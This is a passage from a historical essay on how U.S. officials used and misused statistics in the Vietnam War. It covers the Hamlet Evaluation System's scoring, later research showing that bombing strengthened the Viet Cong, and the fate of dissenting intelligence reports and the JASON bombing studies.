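At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave Westmoreland several goals for the year, according to Daddis. They wanted more of the population living in secure areas, more enemy bases out of use, progress in pacifying the most important districts, and the enemy losing troops as fast as it could replace them. Westmoreland treated these goals as a sequence and put attrition first, which helps explain why the body count became so prominent among MACV's many indicators.

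In October 1967 officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA, including members of the Systems Analysis Office, spent a week reviewing the indicators. They concluded, in a report included in the CIA's declassified file *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1999), that the most frequently used data were "not adequate for the task". People sometimes faked results, different sources disagreed, and reporting rules kept changing. For example, about a quarter of the year's recorded increase in enemy attacks came from a decision to count mortar fire as an attack even when no assault followed. Captured documents and reports from American field officials received little or no systematic analysis alongside the statistics.

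The group wanted indicators that measured results instead of activity, broken down by district and province, and it wanted analysts to read them alongside candid assessments from people who had served in Vietnam. It would have liked a single "Dow Jones" index of how the war was going but admitted that this was not yet feasible. It also proposed monthly written statements on matters that statistics could not capture. Because these were to cover factors that "demonstrate real progress", they would have had much the same bias as the statistics.

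A month later Westmoreland brought Johnson a booklet of MACV charts, known to officials as the "Little Blue Book". One chart showed enemy strength falling from 285,000 in the third quarter of 1966 to 242,000 a year later. According to a note, the figures excluded about 80,000 political personnel, but the note did not mention the militias. In his covering memorandum, Rostow described the charts as the best data available and only part of the evidence behind the commanders' judgments. Johnson liked the booklet so much that he had it sent throughout the executive branch and to selected members of Congress. Carver told colleagues that some of the tables should not have gone out so widely, but he doubted they had done serious damage.

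## Hamlet scores and what later researchers found in them

The Americans also tried to measure who controlled the countryside. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the US mission in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). Every month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there. Provincial advisers reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled the grades.

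*The War in Numbers* describes the six categories and gives the totals. The first report, dated March 15, 1967, covered 11,830 hamlets as they stood at the end of January.

| Category | Meaning | Hamlets, January 1967 | Hamlets, January 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The government has essentially eliminated the Viet Cong and provides good services | 156 | 440 |
| B and C | The government has reasonably secure control, but services are weaker and there may be some enemy presence | 4,544 | 8,734 |
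| D | The Viet Cong have a significant presence at night | 2,347 | 1,471 |
| E | The Viet Cong dominate at night, and government programs have little effect even by day | 903 | 96 |
| VC | The Viet Cong are in full control | 3,880 | 599 |

In January 1967 the government had reasonable control (A, B or C) of 40 percent of the hamlets but 55 percent of their population, because the hamlets it controlled were larger. American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling had driven almost everyone out of some enemy areas, and any refugee who resettled in a government hamlet would have counted as a gain in the population figure.

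The ratings could also fall. The share in the top three categories dropped from 45 percent in January 1968 to 40 percent in May, after the Tet Offensive, then rose to 60 percent by January 1969. But by then another 1,668 hamlets had no grade, in most cases probably because nobody had evaluated them.

### From observations to a letter

The original form covered 35 topics. Some were about security, such as Viet Cong attacks, the enemy's political activity and the hamlet's defense plan. Others were about development, such as schools, medical care, public works and the government's response to what people wanted. The adviser compared the hamlet with written guidelines and gave each indicator a letter.

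*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) turned these letters into one score by counting an A as 5 points, a B as 4 and so on down to 1 for an E, then taking the average. If a form has equal numbers of security and development indicators, a hamlet graded B on every security indicator and D on every development indicator averages 3, or a C. A hamlet with the opposite grades also gets a C, although the first hamlet may need a school and the second may need a garrison.

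The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to test the system in 1967, and Pool's team at the company interviewed the advisers in 40 districts. Twenty-two of the advisers could not speak Vietnamese. Three quarters used the South Vietnamese district chief as a source. A third had visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, as had 7 of the 11 who thought their district had poor security. Advisers therefore had the least direct knowledge of the places where the enemy was most active.

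### Checking the advisers' ratings

In 28 of the districts, a separate team of Saigon University students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. Pool and colleagues turned the interviews into ratings and compared these with the advisers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

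| Who the advisers' ratings were compared with | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |

The study called the security ratings "highly reliable", which is generous. A correlation of 0.53 means one set of ratings accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. The overall ratings came within one letter of the villagers' ratings in 68.9 percent of the hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent. But the interviews were rough measures too, and interviewers could not safely visit the worst hamlets, those rated E or VC. Leaving those out makes the correlation look weaker than it would be across the whole country.

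The study concluded that HES was a reasonably reliable guide to security trends, even if individual grades were doubtful. But a trend could reflect a change in the adviser rather than in the hamlet. Advisers tended to change the most ratings at the beginning and middle of their tours. The study suggested that they put an asterisk beside any grade they had changed because they saw the hamlet differently.

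Moïse gives two reasons why the ratings were too high. The more important is that American and South Vietnamese officers could influence the ratings, and they were more likely to advance if their areas seemed to be improving. The other is that the South Vietnamese government might not recognize a hamlet under complete enemy control, which kept it off the list. The Americans found hundreds of unlisted hamlets in the months after the first report. This second bias was probably small. Adding 500 enemy hamlets to the first report, for example, would have lowered the share under reasonable government control from 40 to 38 percent.

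Pool and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that advisers inflated their ratings. The ratings did not rise during an adviser's tour. They were no more optimistic than the other sources on security, but they were more optimistic on development and overall. The advisers' average was more than one letter above the analysts' in 7 of the 28 districts, and more than one letter below in only one.

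The two accounts may be compatible. An honest adviser could still pass on the optimism of a district chief whose career depended on progress. Hamlet chiefs had similar reasons to be optimistic, so their agreement with the advisers doesn't rule out a shared bias. The analysts' ratings are not a fully independent check, since they drew on the same interviews with chiefs and villagers. Moïse still thinks HES was probably more realistic than the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength.

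### The new formula

The military replaced the advisers' subjective letter grades after McNamara had left office. In the new system, which Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstruct in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions, and a computer calculated the grade. The military piloted the system in 1969 without circulating the scores, and planners began receiving them in 1970.

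The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups called submodels. For each submodel, it used Bayes's rule to update the probability of each grade from A to E, with the adviser's answers as evidence.

Suppose a submodel has two questions, and the adviser reports that no armed Viet Cong entered the hamlet and that the village has no active guerrilla squad. The formula starts by giving each grade a 20 percent chance. It then multiplies each grade's chance by the probability of each answer in a hamlet of that grade, and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. The probabilities of the answers in this table are invented.

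| Grade | Chance of no armed Viet Cong | Chance of no guerrilla squad | Probability of the grade, given both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 61.3% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 29.8% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 6.8% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| E | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |

With A worth 5 points and E worth 1, the expected score is 4.498. The computer rounds this to 4, so the hamlet gets a B. If the chance of finding no guerrilla squad in an A hamlet were 81 percent instead of 80, the score would be 4.502 and it would get an A. The multiplication also treats the two answers as independent, although a village with no guerrillas of its own would naturally see fewer armed ones.

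The computer then combined the rounded grades two or three at a time until one was left. For a pair, it took the average and rounded down. If the example hamlet had an A on another submodel, its A and B would average 4.5 and become a B. An A and an E would average 3, so a hamlet that was excellent in one respect and terrible in another would get the same C as one mediocre in both.

The formula was more consistent than the advisers had been, but it still depended on people's judgment. To get the probabilities for one submodel, the designers sent field officers a survey telling them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers threw out any that were more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. Large changes in the score followed real changes in security, but the exact boundaries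 between grades were arbitrary.

### What bombing did to the hamlets

Komer, who had run the pacification program, wrote in 1970 that Vietnam was the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and that making full use of HES might have to be left to academics. They eventually used it to study how American bombing in South Vietnam affected control of the hamlets.

The Air Force tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were already strong or gaining ground. If bombed hamlets later had more insurgents, the bombing may have caused the increase, or the insurgents may have already been gaining there.

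In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) found that bombing civilians shifted control toward the Viet Cong. They used several statistical methods, including matching bombed hamlets with similar ones. One test estimated how bombing in September 1969 affected Viet Cong activity over the autumn. To isolate the effect, it used only the differences in bombing that each hamlet's Viet Cong activity in July and August could predict. Dell and Querubin object that this is unlikely to work, because a hamlet with many insurgents in August will probably have many in October, bombed or not.

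They solved this by using the rounding of the scores. A hamlet that scored 4.49 on a submodel was practically identical to one that scored 4.51, but it could get a lower overall grade. The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so planners saw only the grade. If hamlets just below a boundary were bombed more and later had more insurgents than hamlets just above it, the bombing probably explained the difference.

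The grade affected the bombing. In a sample of about 12,200 hamlets, falling just below a grade boundary raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near a populated area by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28 percent. Hamlets that barely earned an A had about a 5 percent chance of a strike in a given month, while those that just missed one had about a 10 percent chance. The two groups had been alike before the scores came out. In 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them, the boundaries made no difference to the bombing.

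This is strong evidence for part of the false-rigor claim, since planners treated nearly identical hamlets differently because of a rounded number. They had some reason to use the grades, because a lower grade usually meant a less secure hamlet, and they also considered enemy movements and the safety of friendly troops. But they could not tell which hamlets had narrowly missed a different grade. Most air strikes in the South were planned in advance under a quota, and more than half did not respond to current intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to assign a strike, but the military shortened this process as the air war grew.

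The next table shows the effects of going from no bombing to the average amount, which was strikes in 26 percent of months. The effects cover the period through the American withdrawal, and the ranges come from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
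| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 | +4 to +26 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |

The guerrilla squads matter most because their members were local, so the increase did not come only from fighters moving in from elsewhere. The study also found little sign that nearby villages became safer.

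When bombing made a hamlet less secure, the hamlet's next quarterly score was likely to fall, which made another strike more likely. A planner could have read each drop as a reason to bomb again, even though the earlier bombing had helped cause it.

The direction of these effects is much better established than their size. Falling below a boundary raised the long-run share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points, so the estimates for a 26-point increase depend on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to that share. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that were bombed or spared because of their grade. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it anyway, and the study cannot show whether those strikes worked.

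Most of the outcome data come from HES itself, and advisers might have reported more enemy activity to justify the strikes. Other records make it less likely that such reporting is the whole explanation. American ground operations became more common near heavily bombed hamlets. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a boundary reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective against the insurgents.

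A comparison of two military regions supports the same conclusion. The Marines, who ran the northernmost region, put more effort into development and living alongside villagers, while the Army, in the region to the south, relied more on firepower. Near the boundary between them, hamlets on the Marine side suffered fewer attacks, and people there thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Dell and Querubin cannot rule out that other differences between the two services contributed.

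An analyst in 1972 with access to the tapes might have noticed that bombed hamlets were doing worse, because a simpler regression that does not use the boundaries gives similar estimates. But the Air Force could have replied that it had bombed them because they were in trouble. Dell and Querubin addressed that objection in a study published 44 years after the American withdrawal, for which they had to recalculate the unrounded scores. They found the once-classified probability tables among uncataloged documents at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' answers were on computer tapes that would probably have been destroyed if someone had not subpoenaed them for a lawsuit involving IBM.

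## Case records: what happened to dissenting reports

Dell and Querubin's evidence that bombing had backfired came decades after the war, but officials in Washington had plenty of warnings at the time. In the best-documented cases from 1962 to 1965, officials did not regularly give more weight to dissent backed by figures than to dissent in words, nor did they regularly discount encouraging reports based on interviews. We would expect them to have done both if numbers had displaced other kinds of knowledge.

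### Two stories about McNamara

The usual evidence that McNamara trusted only numbers is a remark he made in May 1962, at the end of his first visit to Vietnam: "Every quantitative measurement we have shows that we're winning this war." It was in print by 1965, in Arthur Schlesinger's memoir of the Kennedy White House, *A Thousand Days*. Neil Sheehan, a wire-service reporter in Saigon in 1962, later wrote in *A Bright Shining Lie* (1988) that McNamara said it to him in reply when Sheehan asked how anyone could be so confident so soon. McNamara very probably said something close to it, though the line was already famous when Sheehan published his account. That spring, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) judged that the Viet Cong "almost certainly continue to retain the military initiative".

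The evidence for the other story is weaker. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer who had advised South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in the 1950s, recalled McNamara showing him a list of things to measure in the war. Lansdale told him that the most important one was missing, and McNamara penciled in "X factor", meaning what ordinary Vietnamese people felt. In a popular version, McNamara then erased it because he could not measure it. The only sources are Lansdale's own account, given long afterwards, and retellings by people who heard it from him, such as his colleague Rufus Phillips. Lansdale had lost most of his influence over Vietnam policy by then and had reason to remember McNamara unkindly. The conversation may well have happened, but the erasure is too neat an ending to be treated as reliable.

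In his notes from a trip in the fall of 1963, McNamara predicted that "sympathy for the VC will build up", according to *The Fall of 1963*, a chapter of the history *"I Made Mistakes"*. He also recorded that American advisers in the Mekong Delta had told him there had been little or no progress in winning people over.

### A pessimistic estimate rewritten

Early in 1963 the CIA's Office of National Estimates drafted NIE 53-63, a national intelligence estimate on South Vietnam. The main drafter was George Carver, who later gave in to MACV over enemy strength. According to Ford's *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam*, the draft listed "very great weaknesses" in the South Vietnamese forces, including a lack of firm leadership at every level, poor morale, distrust between peasants and soldiers, and Communist agents inside the army. INR's analysts objected that the draft was not pessimistic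 enough, according to Prados's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent the draft back and told the drafters to interview officials who had worked in Vietnam, mainly military officers and CIA operations staff. The Joint Chiefs, MACV and the embassy in Saigon also protested, and the drafters gave way. The final version, *NIE 53-63 Prospects in South Vietnam* (1963), opens with the judgment that "Communist progress has been blunted and that the situation is improving".

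Prados overstates slightly in calling this the opposite of the draft. The conclusions still describe the situation as fragile and warn that nobody can predict the war's course "with any confidence". The text also still mentions the shortage of aggressive leaders and the Communist penetration of the army, but only several pages in, and a busy reader would have remembered the first sentence instead.

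Numbers had little to do with the change. The published conclusions contain no statistics, and most figures in the text are force sizes. McCone replaced the analysts' judgment with that of people who had been in the field and were running the programs that the estimate was supposed to assess. Both judgments were expressed in words.

On May 8, three weeks after the estimate came out, government forces broke up a demonstration in Hue over the right to fly Buddhist flags. Protests spread, and several Buddhists burned themselves to death. On June 21 INR warned in a paper that a renewed crisis could threaten Diem more than the insurgency did. In July the agencies adopted this view in a new estimate and quoted large parts of the paper, according to INR's *The Trouble With Diem*, a chapter of the bureau's 1969 review of its own record. By September McCone himself was warning Kennedy that the war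 was going badly and getting worse.

### Conflicting reports from the field

That month Kennedy sent two officials to Vietnam together for a few days. Victor Krulak, a Marine general, talked to dozens of American advisers and reported that the war was going well despite the political crisis. Joseph Mendenhall, a diplomat who had served in Saigon, spent his time in the cities and reported fear, hatred of the regime and a near breakdown of civil government. When they briefed Kennedy on September 10, he asked, "The two of you did visit the same country, didn't you?" Krulak answered that he had given the national view and Mendenhall the metropolitan one. Phillips, who ran the American rural aid program, then contradicted Krulak about the countryside and said the war was going badly in the Delta. Krulak replied that he would take the word of General Harkins, MACV's commander, over Phillips's.

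Both men had relied on conversations, so counting does not explain why they disagreed. Each had mostly talked to people likely to confirm what his department already believed, and Mendenhall had been recommending Diem's removal since the summer of 1962. Kennedy responded by sending two more senior officials, McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

McNamara and Taylor reported back on October 2, and Kennedy's taping system recorded the conversation. In the transcript, which Hughes and Selverstone published as *Lyndon B. Johnson, John F. Kennedy, George W. Ball, David E. Bell*, McNamara cautioned that the statistics were "subject to many qualifications", though they were the best indicators available. Taylor said that the more he saw, "the more unsure I am of the figures", especially those for the Viet Cong. He thought the only firm enemy figure was the number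 killed, because troops were now counting the bodies.

Kennedy then asked about Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, who had advised a South Vietnamese division in the Delta. Vann had criticized the division's performance to the press after a battle in which the Viet Cong shot down five American helicopters. McNamara said Vann came from an area where the hamlet program had expanded too fast. Taylor added that in such a varied war, an officer who stayed in one place "could see almost anything and honestly report almost anything". He assured Kennedy that senior officers had talked to Vann thoroughly. But the editors note that Vann had been due to brief the Joint Chiefs on July 8, and that someone canceled the meeting hours before it began.

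A few minutes later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, brought up a report by an Australian, whom the editors identify as Colonel Ted Serong, a counterinsurgency expert advising Harkins. Taylor had asked Harkins to comment and had got the records out. He said the report was wrong "unless you just take one week or one very narrow period" and that the indicators were generally favorable.

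These two exchanges are the best evidence from this period for the displacement claim. Taylor was right that one district cannot represent a whole country, and checking a local report against national figures is sensible if those figures are good. But he had just told the president that he didn't trust the national figures, and he asked the commander whose progress was in question to do the checking.

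*The Fall of 1963* defends McNamara. It portrays him as having private doubts and using public optimism to keep the South Vietnamese motivated and an American withdrawal on schedule. His notes describe a "miserably planned hamlet program" in one area and another area that was "not working as much as they claim". The chapter also cites his remark on the tape, "He's not a strong officer", which it takes to be about Harkins. But the remark comes right after Taylor dismisses the Australian report, so it could just as easily be about Serong. McNamara also expressed optimism in private, telling Kennedy he believed the military campaign could be finished in three of the country's four regions in 1964 and in the last in 1965.

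### The military's own statistics: RFE-90

Three weeks later INR used MACV's own figures to argue the opposite. Roger Hilsman, who had led the bureau until that spring and was now the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, thought the military was claiming progress where there was none. He asked his successor, Thomas L. Hughes, to have the statistics examined. The job went to Louis Sarris, who had covered South Vietnam since 1957. The bureau never had more than about 350 people, and in the early 1960s it had only one analyst on South Vietnam and one on North Vietnam.

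Sarris compared the months before and after the Buddhist crisis began, using only statistics that the Defense Intelligence Agency got from MACV. He reported the results on October 22, 1963, in memorandum RFE-90, "Statistics on the War Effort in South Vietnam Show Unfavorable Trends", whose abstract is in the State Department's published record. He found that since July, Viet Cong casualties, weapons losses and defections had been falling, while armed attacks and other incidents had been rising. He concluded that the government's military position might have slipped back to where it had been six months to a year earlier.

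In his memorandum, Sarris called the figures "neither thoroughly trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory as criteria". He pointed out that the decline coincided with the political crisis, but allowed that the Viet Cong's greater effort might have reversed the earlier gains even without the crisis. He could dispute MACV's claim of progress without showing that its figures were right, because MACV based the claim on those figures and, according to them, progress had stopped.

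The Joint Chiefs wrote a long complaint listing matters on which soldiers were expert and civilian analysts supposedly were not. They conceded that the South Vietnamese offensive had not reached its best level but said it was "on the way thereto". McNamara forwarded the complaint to Secretary of State Dean Rusk with a short note, which Prados quotes. McNamara wrote that "the matter will die" if Rusk would confirm that his department did not put out military assessments without consulting the Pentagon first.

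McNamara's note was about who had the right to issue Sarris's numbers, and it disputed none of them. The Pentagon did offer some arguments on the substance. It countered a statistical claim with a qualitative one, that the confidence and fighting efficiency of the South Vietnamese forces had risen. INR replied with an attaché's report that a senior South Vietnamese commander feared desertions as high as 80 percent among his troops. The Pentagon also cited estimates of Viet Cong strength, but INR pointed out that MACV had just changed how it made them, so the old and new figures could not be compared.

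Rusk called in Hughes and Sarris, praised the bureau's work and asked what he should do. Sarris believed McNamara was threatening to go to the president. Hughes recalled telling Rusk that he had not become director to be told what to report. Rusk accepted that but wanted to calm McNamara down. On November 8 Hughes sent Rusk a point-by-point rebuttal by Sarris, who nonetheless agreed that military assessments were basically the Pentagon's responsibility. Rusk wrote to McNamara the same day. In the letter, printed in the State Department's *U.S. Relations With the Provisional Government of Vietnam, November 2-22, 1963*, he repeated almost word for word the sentence McNamara had asked for. He added that he had asked for any memorandum with military appraisals to be "coordinated with your Department" before it went to other agencies.

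It is hard to tell how much this silenced the bureau. Prados concludes that the instruction meant "exactly nothing", because Rusk never enforced it and no later report drew a similar complaint. But Hughes, in *INR'S Vietnam Study in Context*, writes that Rusk promised INR would always consult the Pentagon on such matters, "as indeed we did". Sarris, the analyst who had found the problem in the military statistics, did not return to them for some time. He said that his office was busy with political reporting for a long time afterwards, which may explain the gap, since generals had overthrown and killed Diem a week before Rusk's letter.

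The finding itself was well received. In December Lyndon Johnson, now president, read a review of the military situation, apparently RFE-90, and was impressed. In February 1964 the intelligence agencies noted in a new estimate that Diem's government had doctored its statistics. By then Diem was dead, and officials could blame the bad figures on him.

### Warnings about escalation, 1964–1965

The debate then moved to whether the United States should bomb North Vietnam and send its own troops to the South. Dissenters on this question mostly predicted how Hanoi would react, and neither side had much numerical evidence.

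CIA analysts had been pessimistic for years. Ford, who was one of them, says they had no secret data or special method. But many had worked on Indochina longer than their military colleagues, and had watched French officers send home similarly hopeful reports before France lost its war there in 1954. They were also not responsible for training the South Vietnamese army, so its failures did not reflect on them. They argued that the enemy would match any escalation and accept huge losses, and that the war had to be won in the villages. "But no one in the administration wanted to listen," Ford writes. He admits that some analysts became too fixed in their pessimism and that a few of their judgments were badly wrong. His list of the obstacles they faced begins with beliefs about world communism, American credibility and the domino theory. When the White House finally asked about that theory in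 mid-1964, the estimators replied that they did not expect the rest of the Far East to fall rapidly to communism if South Vietnam and Laos did, but their answer made no difference.

The Joint Chiefs' war-gaming staff produced another warning. In its SIGMA games of April and September 1964, teams of officials and officers played the governments involved, and a control team decided what followed from each move. In both games, American pressure on the North failed to make Hanoi give up the war in the South, and the American side was drawn toward a larger war. McGeorge Bundy and other senior officials took part in the second game. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, used its results in a long memorandum against escalation that October, but Rusk, McNamara and Bundy were unconvinced. They had some reason for doubt, since a game's outcome depends on what the players and control team already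 believe about Hanoi, but they had no better evidence that bombing would work.

In February 1965, as Johnson approved Rolling Thunder, most of the intelligence agencies predicted that Hanoi would offer concessions to get a pause in the bombing. Hughes dissented for INR in a footnote, arguing that Hanoi would think its gains in the South outweighed the damage. By early June, three months after the bombing began, the other agencies had come to agree with INR. In September Hughes dissented from an entire estimate in sixteen paragraphs, nearly half the length of the document. INR was less reliable on China. It repeatedly warned that Chinese jets would probably defend North Vietnam. Beijing had promised Hanoi that they would, but they never did.

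Johnson's response to dissent depended largely on who was dissenting. That February, Hughes spent an afternoon and evening briefing Vice President Hubert Humphrey on the latest intelligence. Humphrey then sent Johnson a private memorandum on the politics of the war, where he thought he had the most influence. Johnson was furious and shut him out of Vietnam policy for the rest of the year. Yet Johnson encouraged Ball and Senator Mike Mansfield to keep writing against the war. Hughes believed Johnson was confident that both men would keep supporting him in public.

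### The prisoner interviews

The RAND Corporation's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors are the clearest case of qualitative evidence that officials wanted to hear. Mai Elliott, who worked on the project in Saigon, describes it in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, began in 1964 and found a disciplined enemy that believed in its cause. Leon Gouré, who took over around the end of the year, reported that air attacks and shelling were wearing down Viet Cong morale, and that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing fire. McNamara was interested enough to greatly expand the project's budget. Konrad Kellen, a RAND colleague who studied the same kind of interviews, came to think that the United States could not break the enemy's will.

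The project was a systematic attempt to learn what Vietnamese people felt, which is close to what Lansdale said McNamara had left out, and McNamara paid for more of it. Gouré's optimism about firepower also conflicts with Dell and Querubin's later finding, based on the hamlet records, that bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. In this case, careful use of those records would have corrected the conclusions drawn from the interviews.

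In these cases, dissent failed mainly because it was unwelcome. Sarris used the military's own numbers and was still effectively reprimanded, while Gouré relied on conversations and received more funding. The main exception is Taylor's treatment of Vann and the Australian, where he could cite national indicators as a respectable reason to set aside what people in the field had seen.

All of these dissenters put their views in writing or raised them in a meeting, and most had a title and the backing of a department. A district adviser who filled in the form and left out the doubts it had no space for would not appear in any of these files. The displacement claim may be truer of such people, but that can't be determined from the disputes in Washington.

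## Internal evaluations: what JASON and the CIA found about the bombing

A year after Johnson approved Rolling Thunder, officials had plenty of numbers about the bombing, such as sorties flown and trucks destroyed. They also had secret studies of whether it was weakening the enemy in the South.

### The fuel strikes of June 1966

In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs recommended bombing North Vietnam's fuel depots. The country had no oil fields or refineries, and nearly all its fuel came by Soviet tanker to the port of Haiphong. Thirteen sites held 97 percent of its storage capacity, and American aircraft had already hit four of them. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the Chiefs argued that no other set of targets would do more to hamper the movement of supplies, because most supplies moved by truck and motor boat. They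 rated the North's ability to recover as "very poor".

A study by the Chiefs' own staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave the Chiefs reason for doubt. The North could store about 179,000 metric tons of fuel but needed only 32,000 to keep up its current consumption, so bombers would have to destroy 82 percent of the capacity to cut it below that level. In December the CIA added that the communist forces in South Vietnam didn't depend on fuel from the North at all. At the current level of fighting they needed only about 12 tons a day of other supplies from outside, and the CIA expected these to keep arriving.

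Rostow based his argument on the Allied bombing of Germany's oil in the Second World War. German fighter planes and tanks ran short of fuel sooner than the size of the reserves suggested, because much of the apparent reserve was already committed to filling the supply system. This is a good reason to distrust estimates based only on the size of stocks. But the Viet Cong, unlike the German army, did not run on the oil being bombed.

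McNamara recommended the strikes in March 1966. Johnson delayed them for three months, and they began on June 29. Pilots apparently destroyed the whole Hanoi tank farm and about 80 percent of the one at Haiphong, with the loss of one aircraft. On July 8 McNamara told the Pacific command that Johnson wanted the complete "strangulation" of the fuel system. By the end of the month the DIA reported that bombing had destroyed 70 percent of the capacity at the large sites.

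Total fuel storage capacity, including the smaller sites, had fallen from about 185,000 tons to 75,000, still more than twice what the North needed. Tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night. More fuel arrived in drums, which crews hid at hundreds of places along the waterways. In September 1966 the CIA and the DIA agreed there was no evidence of a fuel shortage, and men and supplies were still moving south. By the end of the year, after six months of attacks, the estimated capacity was 84,000 to 94,000 tons, higher than in July. Either the North was adding small sites faster than pilots could destroy them, or analysts were finding ones they had missed.

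Unlike the body count, which was often false, the 70 percent figure may well have been accurate, since photographs can show whether a large tank has burned. But it didn't measure whether the bombing had reduced the supplies reaching South Vietnam, which was the objective. The DIA kept reporting the share of capacity destroyed without comparing it with how much the North used or could import.

Misleading numbers explain only part of the decision. The Pentagon's historians describe the depots as "pressure targets, but they could be plausibly sold as interdiction targets", meaning targets bombed to cut off supplies. Many officials wanted to frighten Hanoi by bombing near its main cities, and the fuel calculations mattered much less for that purpose.

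### The CIA's case for heavier bombing

In March 1966 the CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* supported the fuel strikes but judged that the first year of Rolling Thunder had contributed little to its main objectives. American and South Vietnamese forces had flown 42,597 sorties and lost 181 aircraft and 154 men. The campaign had cost about $470 million and done $63 million of damage, or about $7.50 for every dollar of damage. Armed reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled for trucks and other targets of opportunity, made up more than 72 percent of the sorties but did only 21 percent of the damage.

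The dollar value of damage is a poor measure of a bombing campaign, because losing an expensive barracks may delay an army less than losing a cheap bridge. Almost 60 percent of the damage to military facilities was to barracks, and the CIA called the effect of that damage negligible. It also cautioned that armed reconnaissance should be judged mainly by its military, political and psychological effects. Better evidence that the bombing had failed was that the flow of men and supplies to the South had increased and that the attacks had made no discernible difference to Hanoi's determination.

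The CIA nevertheless recommended heavier bombing. The rules had put almost 80 percent of the North's small modern industry out of reach, and three quarters of its people lived in the protected areas. The CIA proposed quickly destroying the fuel depots and the Haiphong cement plant, before the North could take precautions, and then hitting barracks and supply facilities that were still in use. The United States would then mine the ports, forcing imports onto the railways from China, and bomb those railways. The CIA did not expect even this to stop essential supplies from reaching the South. It expected the war to become more expensive for Hanoi and hoped the pressure would affect its leaders, although there was little sign that a year of bombing had done so.

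The Pentagon's historians call the report "apparently very influential" and note that it was bold for an intelligence document to recommend a bombing program. But views within the CIA differed. Its Board of National Estimates had doubted in November that the fuel strikes would do much. On June 8, three weeks before they began, another CIA paper predicted that the North could keep sending men and supplies south without the depots. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the secret history, suggests that the intelligence agencies tended to adjust their estimates to the growing pressure for more bombing, though the June paper is a notable exception.

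In January 1967 the CIA again preferred an unlimited bombing campaign to one confined to Laos and the southern part of North Vietnam. Although its analysts had long been pessimistic about the war, the agency produced some of the strongest arguments for expanding the bombing.

### The two JASON studies

In the spring of 1966 four scientific advisers to the government, George Kistiakowsky and Carl Kaysen of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias of MIT, offered to organize a summer study of technical problems in the war. McNamara accepted and asked the group to consider, among other things, a "fence" across the enemy's infiltration routes. The study ran through JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advised the government through the Institute for Defense Analyses. The study grew to 67 people, 20 of them from the institute's staff, and opened in June with ten days of briefings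 by the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. The scientists had helped develop advanced weapons and were not known as critics of the war.

The JASON group reported at the end of August 1966 that, as of July, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South at their current level. Most North Vietnamese were subsistence farmers, so there was little worth bombing. The country served mainly as a "logistic funnel" for Soviet and Chinese supplies, and the forces in the South needed so few supplies that the roads, trails and waterways had capacity to spare. The North had enough underemployed workers to repair the damage, and its allies replaced what was lost. Trucks in Laos used less than 5 percent of the North's fuel. The group granted that restrictions on targets had made the bombing less effective, but it expected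 the other obstacles to defeat a larger campaign too.

The JASON scientists relied heavily on government intelligence. Some of their sentences closely follow the CIA's March report, including one saying that the North could pass the cost of the damage to Moscow and Beijing, and had done so. Yet JASON used this evidence to argue against the heavier bombing that the CIA had argued for. They disagreed mainly about whether more pain would change minds in Hanoi. JASON cited historical and social research showing that a direct attack on a society tends to increase support for its government.

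The group also criticized official evaluations of the war because analysts tabulated the bombing damage and assessed the fighting in the South without examining how one affected the other. JASON found "no firm basis" for saying whether any feasible level of military effort would achieve American objectives. Its criticism is close to the false-rigor claim, but it came from scientists who worked with numbers professionally.

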